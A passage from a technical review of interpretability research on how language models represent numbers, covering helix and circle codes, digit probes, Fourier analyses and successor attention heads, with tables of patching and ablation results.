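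They then trained 703 networks of each of four designs: transformers with constant attention, transformers with learned attention, perceptrons that receive the sum of the two vectors, and perceptrons that receive the two vectors side by side. Only the last design produced a torus. The others, including the standard transformers, mostly produced discs. They also examined a frequency group in the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found that a flat disc accounted for more than 99% of the variation in its neurons' inputs. They concluded that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not arise naturally, and that all four designs compute the same map from two circles to one through different intermediate steps.

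The finding about discs is convincing, and it corrects a mistake about what the MLP receives. The claim of "the same algorithm" is stronger, and some of the paper's own measurements are evidence against it. The statistical distance between the two kinds of transformer on gradient symmetricity was 0.77, more than half the distance from either to the side-by-side perceptrons (1.26 and 1.38). Some neurons in the learned-attention networks also received an extra wave in $a+b$, which only attention could have supplied. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe attention in these networks as a weak nonlinearity. That fits the formula for an attention head given earlier, where the first term is the Pizza's midpoint and the second adds some products. A standard transformer therefore seems to use mostly the Pizza algorithm, with a small contribution from the Clock.

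Some trained networks do produce Clock-like outputs, whatever mechanism they use. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks to add modulo 31 with several learning rules and found a distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 in every run, higher than in the original Clock example. It also shows that a good fit to one formula is not enough to identify the algorithm, because the terms of the Clock formula explain 81% of the variance in the logits of an artificial, pure Pizza, and the reverse is equally true.

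Without the factor $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$, "plus $b$" would be a rotation on each circle, turning every $a$ through the same angle and keeping its length. The factor leaves the angle correct but shrinks the vector by an amount that depends on $a$. No single 2×2 matrix does that, so the Pizza's "plus $b$" is not a linear operator on the circle, although it gives the same answers as a rotation.

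## How language models lay out numbers

The small networks in the previous section learned only modular addition, which circles suit well. Language models learn from ordinary text, where a number has a size as well as a remainder, so 99 is far from 0. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, still found circles, combined with a line, in how three language models represent numbers.

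### The generalized helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark began by running GPT-J, an open model from 2021, on every whole number from 0 to 360, each of which is a single token in GPT-J, and storing the residual stream after the first layer. A Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves of different periods, showed strong waves of periods 2, 5 and 10 in the sequence of vectors. The numbers from 0 to 99 also lay in order, almost evenly spaced, along the direction in which their vectors varied most. When larger numbers were included, the position along the direction of greatest variation jumped at 100. GPT-J therefore seems to represent three-digit numbers in a different region, and they concentrated on numbers below 100.

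A curve that goes around while it moves forward is a helix, like a spring. Their model of the vector for a number $a$ is

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^{\top},\qquad B(a)=\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\Big].$$

Here $h_a$ is the residual stream at the token for $a$, and $B(a)$ is a short list of values determined by $a$. Each column of the matrix $C$ is a direction in the residual stream, and the matching entry of $B(a)$ sets how far $h_a$ extends in that direction. With a single period, the vectors lie on an ordinary helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark use the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 and call the result a generalized helix, which is four circles that share one line. They included 100 partly because the wave with that period was strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

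To see how the code works, take 17, the example in Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a 2026 article by an interpretability company. Each circle records the remainder of 17 after division by the circle's period:

| Period | Remainder | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 7 | 252° | −0.31 | −0.95 |
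| 100 | 17 | 61.2° | 0.48 | 0.88 |

These cosines and sines, together with the linear coordinate 17, are the nine entries of $B(17)$. The matrix $C$ turns them into the 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream. The period-2 circle consists of only two points, one for even numbers and one for odd, because $\sin(\pi a)$ is zero for every whole number $a$.

The code is redundant because a number's position on the largest circle determines its position on all the others. Similarly, a remainder of 7 after division by 10 implies remainders of 1 and 2 after division by 2 and 5. Goodfire compares the code to a residue number system, which represents a number by its remainders for several divisors, though these usually have no common factor. The article suggests that the small circles help because the large ones are imprecise. On the period-100 circle, 16, 17 and 18 are only 3.6 degrees apart, but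 on the period-2 circle 17 is opposite both its neighbours. The small circles alone cannot separate 17 from 27 or 37. But once they show that the last digit is 7, the large circle only has to distinguish numbers that are 36 degrees apart, so it can be ten times less precise.

In this layout, "+3" could simply be a translation by 3 along the line, combined with rotations of 180, 216, 108 and 10.8 degrees on the four circles. Such maps pass the tests of composition and regularity, but that does not show that a model uses them.

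### Testing the helix by patching

Kantamneni and Tegmark found $C$ using all 10,000 problems $a+b$ with both numbers below 100. GPT-J answered 80.5% of them correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. At each layer, they reduced the vectors at the first number to their 100 strongest principal components, the directions of greatest variation. They then used linear regression to find the matrix that best predicts these components from $B(a)$, and converted the result back to full size. This fit uses nine functions to describe a hundred numbers, so it has much less freedom than a matrix fitted to only twelve months.

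A close fit could still miss the information the model uses, so they tested the helix by patching. If the prompt contains 60+25, replacing the vector for 60 with the helix's version of 17 should raise the logit of 42, which is 17+25. The size of the increase shows how much usable information the helix preserves. They averaged over 100 pairs of prompts and compared the helix with four alternatives: the true vector for the number, its nine strongest principal components (PCA), the circles without the line, and a polynomial with nine powers of $a$. The table gives each fit's best result at any layer of GPT-J, as a percentage of the true vector's best result. On $a$ modulo 2, the true vector raised the logit by only 0.98, compared with more than 5 on every other task, so small differences there look large as percentages.

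| Task | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| $a-23$ | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| $a\times1.5$ | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| $a$ modulo 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| solve $x-a=0$ | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

PCA is a strong baseline because its nine directions capture as much of the variation among the vectors as any nine can. But for addition, the helix recovers 86% of the true vector's effect, while PCA recovers only 74%. The helix must therefore capture less of the variation but more of the information the model uses to add. The polynomial recovers 37%. It can represent a number's size, but with only nine terms it cannot follow a wave that changes direction at every step. Removing the line from the helix only slightly reduces the effect it recovers, so most of the useful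 information is in the circles.

Several controls support the result. The helix still beat PCA when fitted on 80% of the numbers and tested by patching with the other 20%. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no effect, which shows that the formula isn't flexible enough to fit just anything. Removing the helix's directions from the residual stream hurt addition about as much as removing the whole vector. The helix and the circles also beat the other two fits at most sizes in Pythia and Llama.

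The helix does worse than PCA on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving $x-a=0$. On division by 5, the polynomial does as well as the helix. That makes sense if the task depends mainly on size, since rounding down discards the remainder. The result for the equation is more puzzling, because the answer is $a$ itself and the model only has to copy the number, yet nine coordinates still leave out a third of the true vector's effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model uses the helix for addition and that other tasks may use other structure as well. Kumar and colleagues compared several shapes at the equals sign in the same three models and preferred variants of the helix, which a later section discusses.

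### Numbers on a line

An older and simpler account is that models represent numbers along a line. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) trained linear probes on LLaMA-2 and Mistral-7B, two open model families that split numbers into single digits. The probes predicted the logarithm of numbers with two to ten digits. Their predictions correlated strongly with the true values at every layer, and nonlinear probes did no better. But at every layer, the linear probes came within 1% of the true value for fewer than half of the numbers.

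Zhu and colleagues also tried to change Mistral-7B's answers by pushing its residual stream along the probe's direction in six consecutive layers. The model gave a larger answer in 73% of problems. This criterion is loose because it counts any increase, and in one example the answer to 2936+3519 went from 6455 to 12515. A logarithmic scale would be a poor layout for "+3", because adding a fixed vector would multiply the number by a constant. But Zhu and colleagues chose the logarithm for numerical stability, so their choice is little evidence of how the models space numbers.

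One patching experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests that the model doesn't use a number line to add. At each digit of a number, a probe can decode the value of the digits so far, such as 567 at the 7 in 5678. The researchers replaced the vector at that 7 with the vector at the third 9 in 9999, where the value so far is 999. The answer to 5678+1234 changed from 6912 to 6932, as if the 7 were a 9. The model used only the digit, even though the value so far could also be decoded.

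A line can fit a model's number vectors closely and still be too imprecise for exact sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's vectors for 0 to 99 with an $R^2$ of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit. They added numbers along the line and took the nearest number as the answer. For sums below 100, this was right less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. Over this range, an $R^2$ of 0.997 still means a typical error of about 1.6, which is too large when the possible answers are 1 apart.

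### Numbers as separate digits

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from the mistakes models make. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers and got the sum wrong, its answer was usually off by a multiple of 10 or 100. For a true sum of 833, an answer like 823 or 633 was more likely than 834. If the model represented numbers as points on a line and misread them slightly, near misses like 834 would be more likely.

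They therefore trained a separate probe for each digit, which maps the residual stream to a point on a circle with ten positions. On unseen numbers up to 2000, the probes recovered every digit 91% of the time for Llama and 92% for Mistral-7B. Mistral has a token for each digit, but Llama has a single token for each number up to 999, so its input doesn't separate 375 into 3, 7 and 5. In most other bases the accuracy was below 20%, and probing for the whole value on a single circle succeeded less than 1% of the time.

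To test whether Llama uses these circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle. Moving the tens digit should change 375 to 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% of cases for the tens digit and 15% for the others, and came close in about half. Editing along a line produced the exact number less than 1% of the time. The circles clearly affect the output, but most edits failed to produce the intended number. The helix may explain these failures. Turning 7 into 2 requires a half turn on the period-10 circle and also a change from odd to even on the period-2 circle. An edit that changed only the first would give the model contradictory information about the last digit.

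As descriptions of the vectors, the three accounts are largely compatible. The line is one coordinate of the helix, and it carries the rough size that linear probes find. The circle for the units digit is identical to the helix's period-10 circle. A noiseless period-100 circle would also pass the tens-digit test perfectly, although it spreads the numbers from 10 to 19 between 36 and 68.4 degrees, while a digit circle puts them all at 36 degrees. If a probe turns the period-100 circle back by 16.2 degrees, every number is within 16.2 degrees of the place for its tens digit, and the border with the next digit is 18 degrees from that place. The margin is under 2 degrees for numbers ending in 0 or 9, so the high accuracy of the real probes suggests that the layout is a little more step-like than a pure circle. Levy and Geva acknowledge that a model may hold several redundant codes.

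The accounts conflict over which part of the code gives exact values, and the evidence favours circles over the line. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, compared four kinds of probe on the embeddings of 0 to 999. Each number has only one embedding, so a probe had to work on numbers it had never seen. A probe built from sine waves was almost perfect for most models and consistently beat probes that assumed a line, a logarithmic scale or binary digits. One exception was OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose embeddings hardly looked periodic and on which the sine probe did poorly. It still made errors in only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions, so clear waves in the embeddings are evidently not necessary for good arithmetic.

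### Periodic spectra and clean remainders

Number embeddings can contain waves without being linearly separable by remainder. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that earlier work tended to treat as one. *Spectral convergence* means that the Fourier transform of the number embeddings has spikes at periods such as 2, 5 and 10. *Geometric convergence* means that a linear probe can sort the embeddings by remainder, for instance into ten groups by last digit.

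The Fourier spectrum of number representations can have a spike at period 10 even when a linear classifier can't reliably identify the last digit. In a one-dimensional example, each number's position is 5 times its last digit plus $B$ times the number of complete tens in it. If $B=0.03$, then 17 is at 35.03 and 997 is at 37.97. All numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38, while those ending in 8 start at 40. If $B=31$, then 17 is at 66, between 20 at 62 and 21 at 67. Numbers with different last digits are now mixed together, and the best linear classifier gets about 11% right, compared with 10% for guessing. The spike at period 10 is the same height in both cases because it depends on the average position for each last digit, and the tens shift all ten averages equally. Fu and colleagues proved more generally that a linear probe can sort numbers by their remainder modulo $T$ only if there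 is some power at period $T$ or its harmonics, but that even very large power doesn't guarantee it can.

A trained network's number embeddings can have a strong period-10 component even when a probe can't recover the last digit from them. Fu and colleagues trained several models of roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text and scored probes with Cohen's $\kappa$, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect sorting. A transformer scored 96 for odd versus even and 85 for the last digit. Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent design, scored 95 and 78. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, stayed at chance on both, although its power at period 10 was greater than the transformer's. The counts of how often each number occurs in the text also have spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, presumably because people favour round numbers, and the LSTM's embeddings seem to contain little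 more than those counts.

Fu and colleagues separated the causes of the two properties by changing the training text. When they replaced every number with a random one, keeping only the overall frequencies, the transformer's spikes survived almost unchanged but its probes fell to chance. When they instead moved whole runs of numbers from one document to another, the score for the last digit fell from 85.4 to 28.8. The spikes therefore need only the frequencies, whereas clean sorting depends on the contexts in which each number appears. The transformer trained on the original text also learned six- and nine-digit addition much faster than the one trained on random numbers, but the layout may not be the only reason, since random numbers would also have kept the model from learning other things about numbers.

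These results weaken Kantamneni and Tegmark's initial Fourier analysis, since an LSTM's embeddings would show the same spikes, but they don't affect the patching tests. The results also show that the helix's four periods are an incomplete list for some models. In Llama-3-8B, a probe sorts numbers by their remainder modulo 3 almost perfectly ($\kappa=99.8$) but does no better than chance modulo 7. In DeepSeek-V3, $\kappa$ is 98.8 for modulo 3, 84.4 for modulo 7 and 92.0 for modulo 9. None of these remainders has an obvious use in adding decimal digits. A high $\kappa$ shows only that the groups are separable, not that they sit in order around a circle.

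### Where the shapes come from

Patterns in text explain part of this geometry. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied word embedding models, which learn only from how often words occur near each other. They proved that if this frequency depends only on the distance between two items, the vectors vary as waves, forming a circle for a cyclic list such as the months and a rippled open curve for years or the number line. This result explains smooth curves but not the special role of 2, 5 and 10, which reflects the decimal system. Tokenization can reinforce that role, as Fu and colleagues showed by training transformers on addition alone, with a tokenizer that cuts numbers into blocks of three digits. In nine-digit addition, each block of the answer is a sum modulo 1000, apart from the carry, and the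 networks learned to separate numbers by their remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When all the numbers and sums fitted into a single block, no sum wrapped around at 1000, the layout varied from run to run, and probes for these remainders stayed near chance. Networks that learned six-digit addition in base 15 separated numbers by their remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 instead.

### The same code across models and layers

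If similar pressures act on every model, different models should arrive at similar layouts. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025; ACL 2026) compares the embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. Similarities between numbers matched across models much better than similarities between random words. All eight models also shared the same 63 strongest Fourier frequencies, but this is less remarkable than it sounds, because Štefánik and colleagues picked 63 as the largest number for which the agreement was perfect. They also left out models with more than 30 billion parameters, which excluded OLMo 2 32B, the known exception.

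Their study tested ordinary sentences, on topics such as dates, medicine and cooking, as well as bare numbers and sums. A probe built from sine waves with learned periods recovered unseen numbers with over 80% accuracy at nearly every layer. Most of the lower scores came from the first and last layers. Probes trained on these sentences also worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts did not work on sentences. This is a reason for caution about the helix, which Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted on a single template.

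Štefánik and colleagues then tested probes on layers the probes had not been trained on. Accuracy was close to 100% except in the first and last layers. If the middle layers all encode numbers the same way, operators could be chained, though much of this consistency probably comes from the residual stream simply carrying vectors forward.

The code also extends, within limits, to numbers of more than one token. A probe on the vector at a long number's last token could recover the preceding three-digit block with 99% accuracy. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers of more than three blocks and was near zero for the block five places back.

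Štefánik and colleagues also tested whether the models use this sinusoidal code for the results of arithmetic. For problems that a model had got wrong, they shifted its internal vector towards one that their probe decoded as the right answer. At the best layer and strength of shift, this corrected up to 30% of errors in multiplication and up to 42% in division. Later layers can therefore turn the code for an answer into the right output. But the researchers supplied the answer, so the test does not show how a model computes the code of a result from the codes of two numbers.

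## Successor heads: from one item in a sequence to the next

The simplest relation between numbers is "the next one". It suits an attention head because the step from one item to the next is the same for every prompt, as is the head's OV matrix. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found heads in many language models that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", "3" into "4" and "first" into "second", with each head using the same matrix for all of these sequences.

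### From Monday to Tuesday

To find these heads, Gould and colleagues did not need to run the models on text. They followed a single path through the weights:

1. The embedding matrix turns "Monday" into a vector.
2. The MLP of the first layer transforms this vector.
3. The head's OV matrix multiplies the result.
4. The unembedding turns the product into logits.

If $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$ and $W_U$ is the unembedding, the logits are

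$$\ell(t)=W_U\,W_{OV}\,\mathrm{MLP}_1(e_t).$$

When the input token $t$ is "Monday", a successor head gives "Tuesday" the highest logit among the items of ordinal sequences. The calculation has to include the first MLP because that layer changes the token vectors a lot and works almost like a second embedding matrix. Ameisen and Batson (2024), in *Circuits Updates*, saw the same sharp change when they replicated the work at Anthropic.

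The path skips all the layers between the first one and the head, so the head gets a vector it would never receive in a real run. The path still gives sensible results for heads in late layers. This fits the finding of Štefánik and colleagues that probes for numbers work on layers they were not trained on.

The *successor score* of a head is the share of items for which the next item gets the highest logit. Gould and colleagues used eight kinds of sequence: numerals, number words, ordinal words such as "third", days, abbreviated days, months, abbreviated months and letters. They found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

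Ameisen and Batson scored every head of an 18-layer model in nearly the same way. The best head mapped about 80% of the items to their successors, and the second best about 60%. For the input "1", the best head raised "2" the most, but also raised "two", "second" and "February", as well as "3" and "4". It lowered almost all items that came earlier in the same list.

A score of 80% means that one matrix covers most of a large and varied domain. But the coverage test is about unseen items, and the language model saw all of these sequences in training. A matrix could get a high score even if it stored "Monday, Tuesday" and "3, 4" as unrelated entries, so we also need to know whether the entries share anything.

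### Position and list

Gould and colleagues proposed that they do. In their account, the vector that the head reads is the sum of an index part, which encodes a position, and a domain part, which encodes the kind of list:

$$x_{\text{March}}\approx v_3+v_{\text{months}},\qquad x_{\text{third}}\approx v_3+v_{\text{ordinals}}.$$

With this code, the head needs only one rule for every list, which is to raise the index by one and keep the domain. If this account is right, the index part of "third" plus the domain part of "Monday" should act like "Wednesday".

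The split explains the runners-up that Ameisen and Batson saw. The OV matrix is linear, so it treats the two parts separately:

$$W_{OV}\,x_{\text{March}}\approx W_{OV}\,v_3+W_{OV}\,v_{\text{months}}.$$

The first term raises every item that is fourth in its sequence, including "4", "fourth" and "April". The second raises all the months. Only "April" is raised by both, so it ends up highest, but "fourth" and "May" are each raised by one.

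Ameisen and Batson found further support by applying independent component analysis to the tables of all the heads in their model. This method expresses many tables as weighted sums of a few shared patterns. One pattern was succession, mostly independent of the list, so that "1" led to "2", "two" and "second" alike. Other patterns raised or lowered a whole category regardless of position. They describe the work as preliminary, but they found the two parts without assuming them.

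Gould and colleagues tested the split into index and domain parts on Roman numerals, which they had excluded from the data used to find it. The parts still decoded to the right numerals, but after the head acted on the vectors, the result was right only 12.5% of the time.

This is the closest thing to a coverage test on unseen items, and the operator mostly fails it. The head may not increment Roman numerals, or the reconstructed vectors may be too imprecise for it to work on, a problem Sutskever and Hinton's first system also had. Either way, the code for position seems to be more general than the operator that uses it.

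### Ten features for the last digit

To see what the index part contains, Gould and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the vectors of numbers after the first MLP. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each vector as a sum of only a few of them. Some features corresponded to last digits. For example, one was active on 7, 17, 27 and so on. Gould and colleagues call these *mod-10 features* and write them $f_0$ to $f_9$. Linear probes and individual neurons of the first MLP also separated numbers by last digit.

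Ten separate features may sound like a rival to the circles of the previous section, but they can describe the same vectors. A feature that is 1 for every number $n$ ending in $d$ and 0 for all other numbers is a sum of waves:

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9}\cos\frac{2\pi k(n-d)}{10}.$$

Apart from a constant, the waves have periods 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix includes those with periods 10, 5 and 2. A sparse autoencoder favours features that are mostly inactive, so it tends to find digits rather than the waves that a Fourier transform finds.

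Gould and colleagues then used the features to change what the head does. They took the vector for "fifth" and replaced its last digit:

$$x_{\text{fifth}}-k f_5+k f_7.$$

The number $k$ sets the strength of the edit. If the head reads the position from these features, it should now output "eighth" instead of "sixth".

For the numbers 20 to 29, such edits succeeded 89% of the time when the new digit was larger than the old one. The figure for months was 53%. The result for months is more surprising, because the features came from numerals and people don't usually write May as a number. It suggests that the vector for May includes something like a digit 5. Consistent with this, Feucht and colleagues later found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same neurons to add months as to add ordinary numbers.

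The edits failed on days and letters. Successor heads do increment both, so they must get the position of a day or letter from something other than the mod-10 features. This counts against a single rule. The heads use one matrix for all eight kinds of sequence, but it seems to contain at least two mechanisms, one for sequences with a decimal code and one or more for the rest.

### A bias towards larger numbers

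The success rates above cover only edits to a larger digit because edits to a smaller one succeed much less often. For example, replacing 5 with 7 is easier than replacing 7 with 5. Gould and colleagues trace this to a general bias in the head, which raises the scores of larger numbers, not just the next one, and lowers the scores of smaller ones. The low scores for earlier items in Ameisen and Batson's table show the same bias in another model.

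A pure rotation would not have this bias. Suppose a head turns the circle of months by 30 degrees and the unembedding compares the result with each month. For the input August, month number $c$ gets the logit

$$\cos\big(30^\circ\,(c-9)\big).$$

Under a rotation, the right answer, September, scores 1, while August and October each score 0.87 because they are one step away. A successor head instead favours the month after the right answer over the month before it. A rotation would also treat all digits alike, so replacing 7 with 5 should be exactly as easy as replacing 5 with 7.

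The bias probably helps prediction. Sequences in ordinary text often skip items, and they go up more often than down. After "from 1990 to", a later year is a much better guess than an earlier one, even if it isn't 1991.

A successor head could still combine a rotation with another operation. For example, it could rotate the helix's circles while using the helix's linear component to raise the logits of larger numbers. Its OV matrix would then be structured but more complicated than a rotation, and its parts could be measured separately.

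### How to look for a rotation in the OV matrix

A direct measurement would use *eigenvalues*, the factors by which a matrix multiplies vectors in certain directions. When an eigenvalue is a complex number, the matrix rotates a plane by the eigenvalue's angle. For example, a quarter-turn matrix has the eigenvalues $i$ and $-i$, whose angles are 90 and −90 degrees.

The eigenvalues of $W_{OV}$ itself are hard to interpret in a successor head because, as Gould and colleagues discuss, the head reads from one space and writes to another. The first MLP puts vectors in the input space, and the unembedding reads from the output space. Part of what $W_{OV}$ does is translate between the two, which also affects its eigenvalues.

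The table of logits avoids this problem. For the twelve months, let $M_{nc}$ be the logit that the head gives to month $c$ when it reads month $n$. Rows and columns both stand for months, so the eigenvalues of $M$ describe what happens to months, whichever spaces the head uses. Two extreme cases show what to look for:

| | Entries of $M$ | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation of one circle | $\cos(30^\circ(c-n-1))$ | two of equal size, at 30° and −30°; the other ten are zero |
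| Lookup table | 1 for the next month, 0 otherwise | twelve of equal size, one every 30° |

A head that rotates a few circles would fall between the two, with a few large pairs and the rest small. The angles show whether the head moves by one month, and the sizes show whether it uses a few circles or a list of separate entries. A preference for later months would make the pattern differ from both.

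This doesn't work for the numbers 1 to 100, because the sequence doesn't wrap around from 100 to 1. A perfect successor table has ones just above the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so all its eigenvalues are zero. It would be better to test one circle at a time. A researcher would find the coordinates $\cos(2\pi n/10)$ and $\sin(2\pi n/10)$ in the vectors that the head reads, find the matching pair in the unembedding vectors, and check whether the OV matrix rotates the first pair onto the second by 36 degrees. The angle should be 72 degrees for period 5 and 180 degrees for period 2.

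Nobody seems to have published either measurement for a successor head, and Gould and colleagues made neither. The first would take little extra work, because Ameisen and Batson have already computed the tables it needs.

Earlier work used eigenvalues to study other kinds of heads. According to Ferrando and colleagues, Elhage and colleagues proposed detecting copying heads by the eigenvalues of the full map from input tokens to output logits. Copying heads have mostly positive eigenvalues because they raise the logits of the tokens they read. A LessWrong post, *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models*, reports large negative eigenvalues in heads that turn "hot" into "cold".

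The angles would need a proper control, because complex eigenvalues are common even in random matrices. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) reports a pair of eigenvalues of about $2.3\pm1.6i$ in a tiny network that learned to work out which person a sentence refers to. Their angle is about 35 degrees, close to the 36 degrees for "+1" on a circle of period 10, although the network's task involves no counting.

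### Why the matrix cannot be applied twice

The difference between input and output space also complicates the composition test. Multiplying by $W_{OV}$ twice could fail to turn Monday into Wednesday even if the operator were structured, because the first product is already in output space.

A fair test, which no one has yet run on successor heads, would need a third matrix, $T$, that maps vectors from output space back to input space. Someone could fit $T$ on some of the lists and check whether $W_{OV}\,T\,W_{OV}$ performs "+2" on the others.

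In practice, models chain "next" through the text, generating one token per step. After a model writes "Tuesday", the word goes back in as an input token, and the embedding and first MLP return it to the space that the head reads. The composition is exact whenever the head's answer is right, because choosing a token discards the errors in the vector.

The regularity test cannot be applied to a successor head, because the head only adds one. A regular family would need related matrices for "+2" and "+3", or a way to change the step of a single head, and Gould and colleagues report neither. A later section discusses how a model infers from examples that it should add one and not two.

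### What happens when the head is missing

A successor score measures what a head would output if it attended to the right token, not whether it does attend to that token or whether its output is large enough to matter. Ameisen and Batson therefore ran their model on sequences such as "1 2 3 4 5" and measured how much replacing each head's output with its average hurt the prediction of the right answer. The three heads with the highest successor scores ranked first, third and fifth. The second- and fourth-ranked heads were in earlier layers and had low scores, so they may help the successor heads find or read the last item.

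Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, extended the approach to 20 relations. They multiplied the embedding, OV and unembedding matrices of each head and checked how often the right answer was among the top tokens. One relation maps a year to the next. When they removed the highest-scoring heads for it from Pythia 12B, up to 150 heads, accuracy on that task fell from 92% to zero, while accuracy on control tasks fell only from 83% to 79%. Removing the same number of other heads at random left accuracy on the year task at 87%. The model therefore depends on this group of heads for the task, although a group that large can hardly count as a single operator.

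Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, traced more of the route. They gave GPT-2 Small prompts like "Kyle was born in February. Bob was born in March", followed by more names and months, and looked for the components that make it continue with the next month. They did the same for numerals and number words. The three tasks share several heads, and Lan and colleagues propose the following division of labour. (Head 9.1 is head 1 in layer 9.)

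- Head 1.5 links items of the same kind, such as months with months.
- Head 4.4 links neighbouring items only if they are in order. It connected months in the right order but ignored shuffled numerals.
- Head 7.11 brings the information to the last token and favours the most recent items.
- Head 9.1 attends almost entirely to the last item. It has a successor score of 87% on the numerals from 1 to 97, which makes it the successor head.
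- The MLP of layer 9 follows, and after it the model's top prediction is usually the next item.

They measured performance as the logit of the next item minus the logit of the last item shown. Removing head 9.1 from the circuit reduced this difference by 35% for numerals, 28% for number words and 43% for months. Removing the MLP of layer 9 reduced it by more than 90%. When they applied the unembedding to the residual stream at each stage, the next item usually became the top prediction only after this MLP.

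Lan and colleagues conclude that the MLP is mainly responsible for the answer and that the head may only boost it or serve as a backup. Their measurements would fit equally well if the MLP received the output of head 9.1, which already points towards the next item, and just amplified it until the next item scored higher than the last one. Patching in the head's output from another prompt and checking whether the MLP's output changes to match could distinguish the two explanations. In either case, the OV matrix alone does not produce GPT-2 Small's answer.

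They found a similar arrangement in Llama-2-7B. Head 20.17 has a successor score of only 33%, but this is far above the average of 0.46% over all 1,024 heads. Removing this head cut performance by 57% for numerals, 40% for number words and 27% for months.

In a further experiment, Llama-2-7B was tested with all the heads of a sequence circuit removed together. It failed on at least 96% of sequences that go up in steps of 1, 2, 3, 10 or 100, and on at least 98% of two-digit additions. With random components removed instead, it failed on 3% to 28% of the sequences and 33% of the additions.

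The damage more likely comes from losing the other heads in the set, which find the relevant numbers and bring them to the last token. Any task with numbers in the prompt would need these heads. A successor head wouldn't help with "2 4 6", because its matrix would raise the probability of 7 instead of 8. The damage therefore doesn't show that Llama adds by repeatedly taking the next number.

### Other jobs of the same head

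Gould and colleagues examined where a successor head in a Pythia model reduced the loss on ordinary text, and found that succession accounted for only part of the reduction. The head also copied earlier tokens and helped to complete acronyms, as in text that gives the name "World Health Organization" and continues with "WHO". In some places it made a later item of a sequence more likely, but not the next one, in line with its bias towards larger numbers.

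The OV matrix of a successor head is a sum of several maps, and which of them has an effect depends on the input. So if the relation "next" corresponds to an operator, that operator is only part of the matrix. Such mixtures seem to be common. In Pythia 12B, Elhelo and Geva found that 20% of the heads they could classify handled relations from more than one category, such as a factual relation and a grammatical one.

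The greater-than bias is useful for tasks that need a larger number but not necessarily the next one. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", a good model continues with a number above 32. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied this task in Pythia models of different sizes throughout training. Successor heads were part of the circuit, and they appeared at about the same time as the ability to do the task, after a few billion tokens of text. GPT-2 Small's head 9.1 also seems to take part in the task. *Beyond Components* (2025) breaks the head's attention into separate directions and finds that some of them focus on the year's final digits.

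Later in training, the successor behaviour of the heads in the Pythia circuits weakened, while performance on the task stayed the same. Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads may do the same work, each with a greater effect on the output. Another possibility is that the heads keep their bias toward larger numbers but become less precise at producing the next one, since the task only requires a larger number.

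### Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE

Most of this work covers GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) compared Pythia 1B with two models from other training pipelines, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLPs for each token. All three continued sequences of five items correctly about 80% of the time.

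Xu searched for successor heads using their attention patterns rather than their OV matrices. When the last token is "Friday", a successor head should attend to "Friday", so Xu picked the five heads in each model that best matched this pattern. The top candidates in OLMo and OLMoE attended to the last item, but the top candidate in Pythia put 91% of its attention on the second-to-last item.

The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when Xu removed the five candidates, and the average loss for five random heads from the same layers.

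| Model | Candidates removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 38 | 21 |
| OLMo 1B | 81 | 58 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 2 | 21 |

The random removals varied widely, with a standard deviation of 30 points in Pythia, so only OLMo's candidates stand out, and only slightly. Removing the heads that attend to the previous token had a clearer effect in OLMoE, causing a drop of 58 points, compared with 28 in Pythia. Xu concludes that the three models continue sequences with different circuits.

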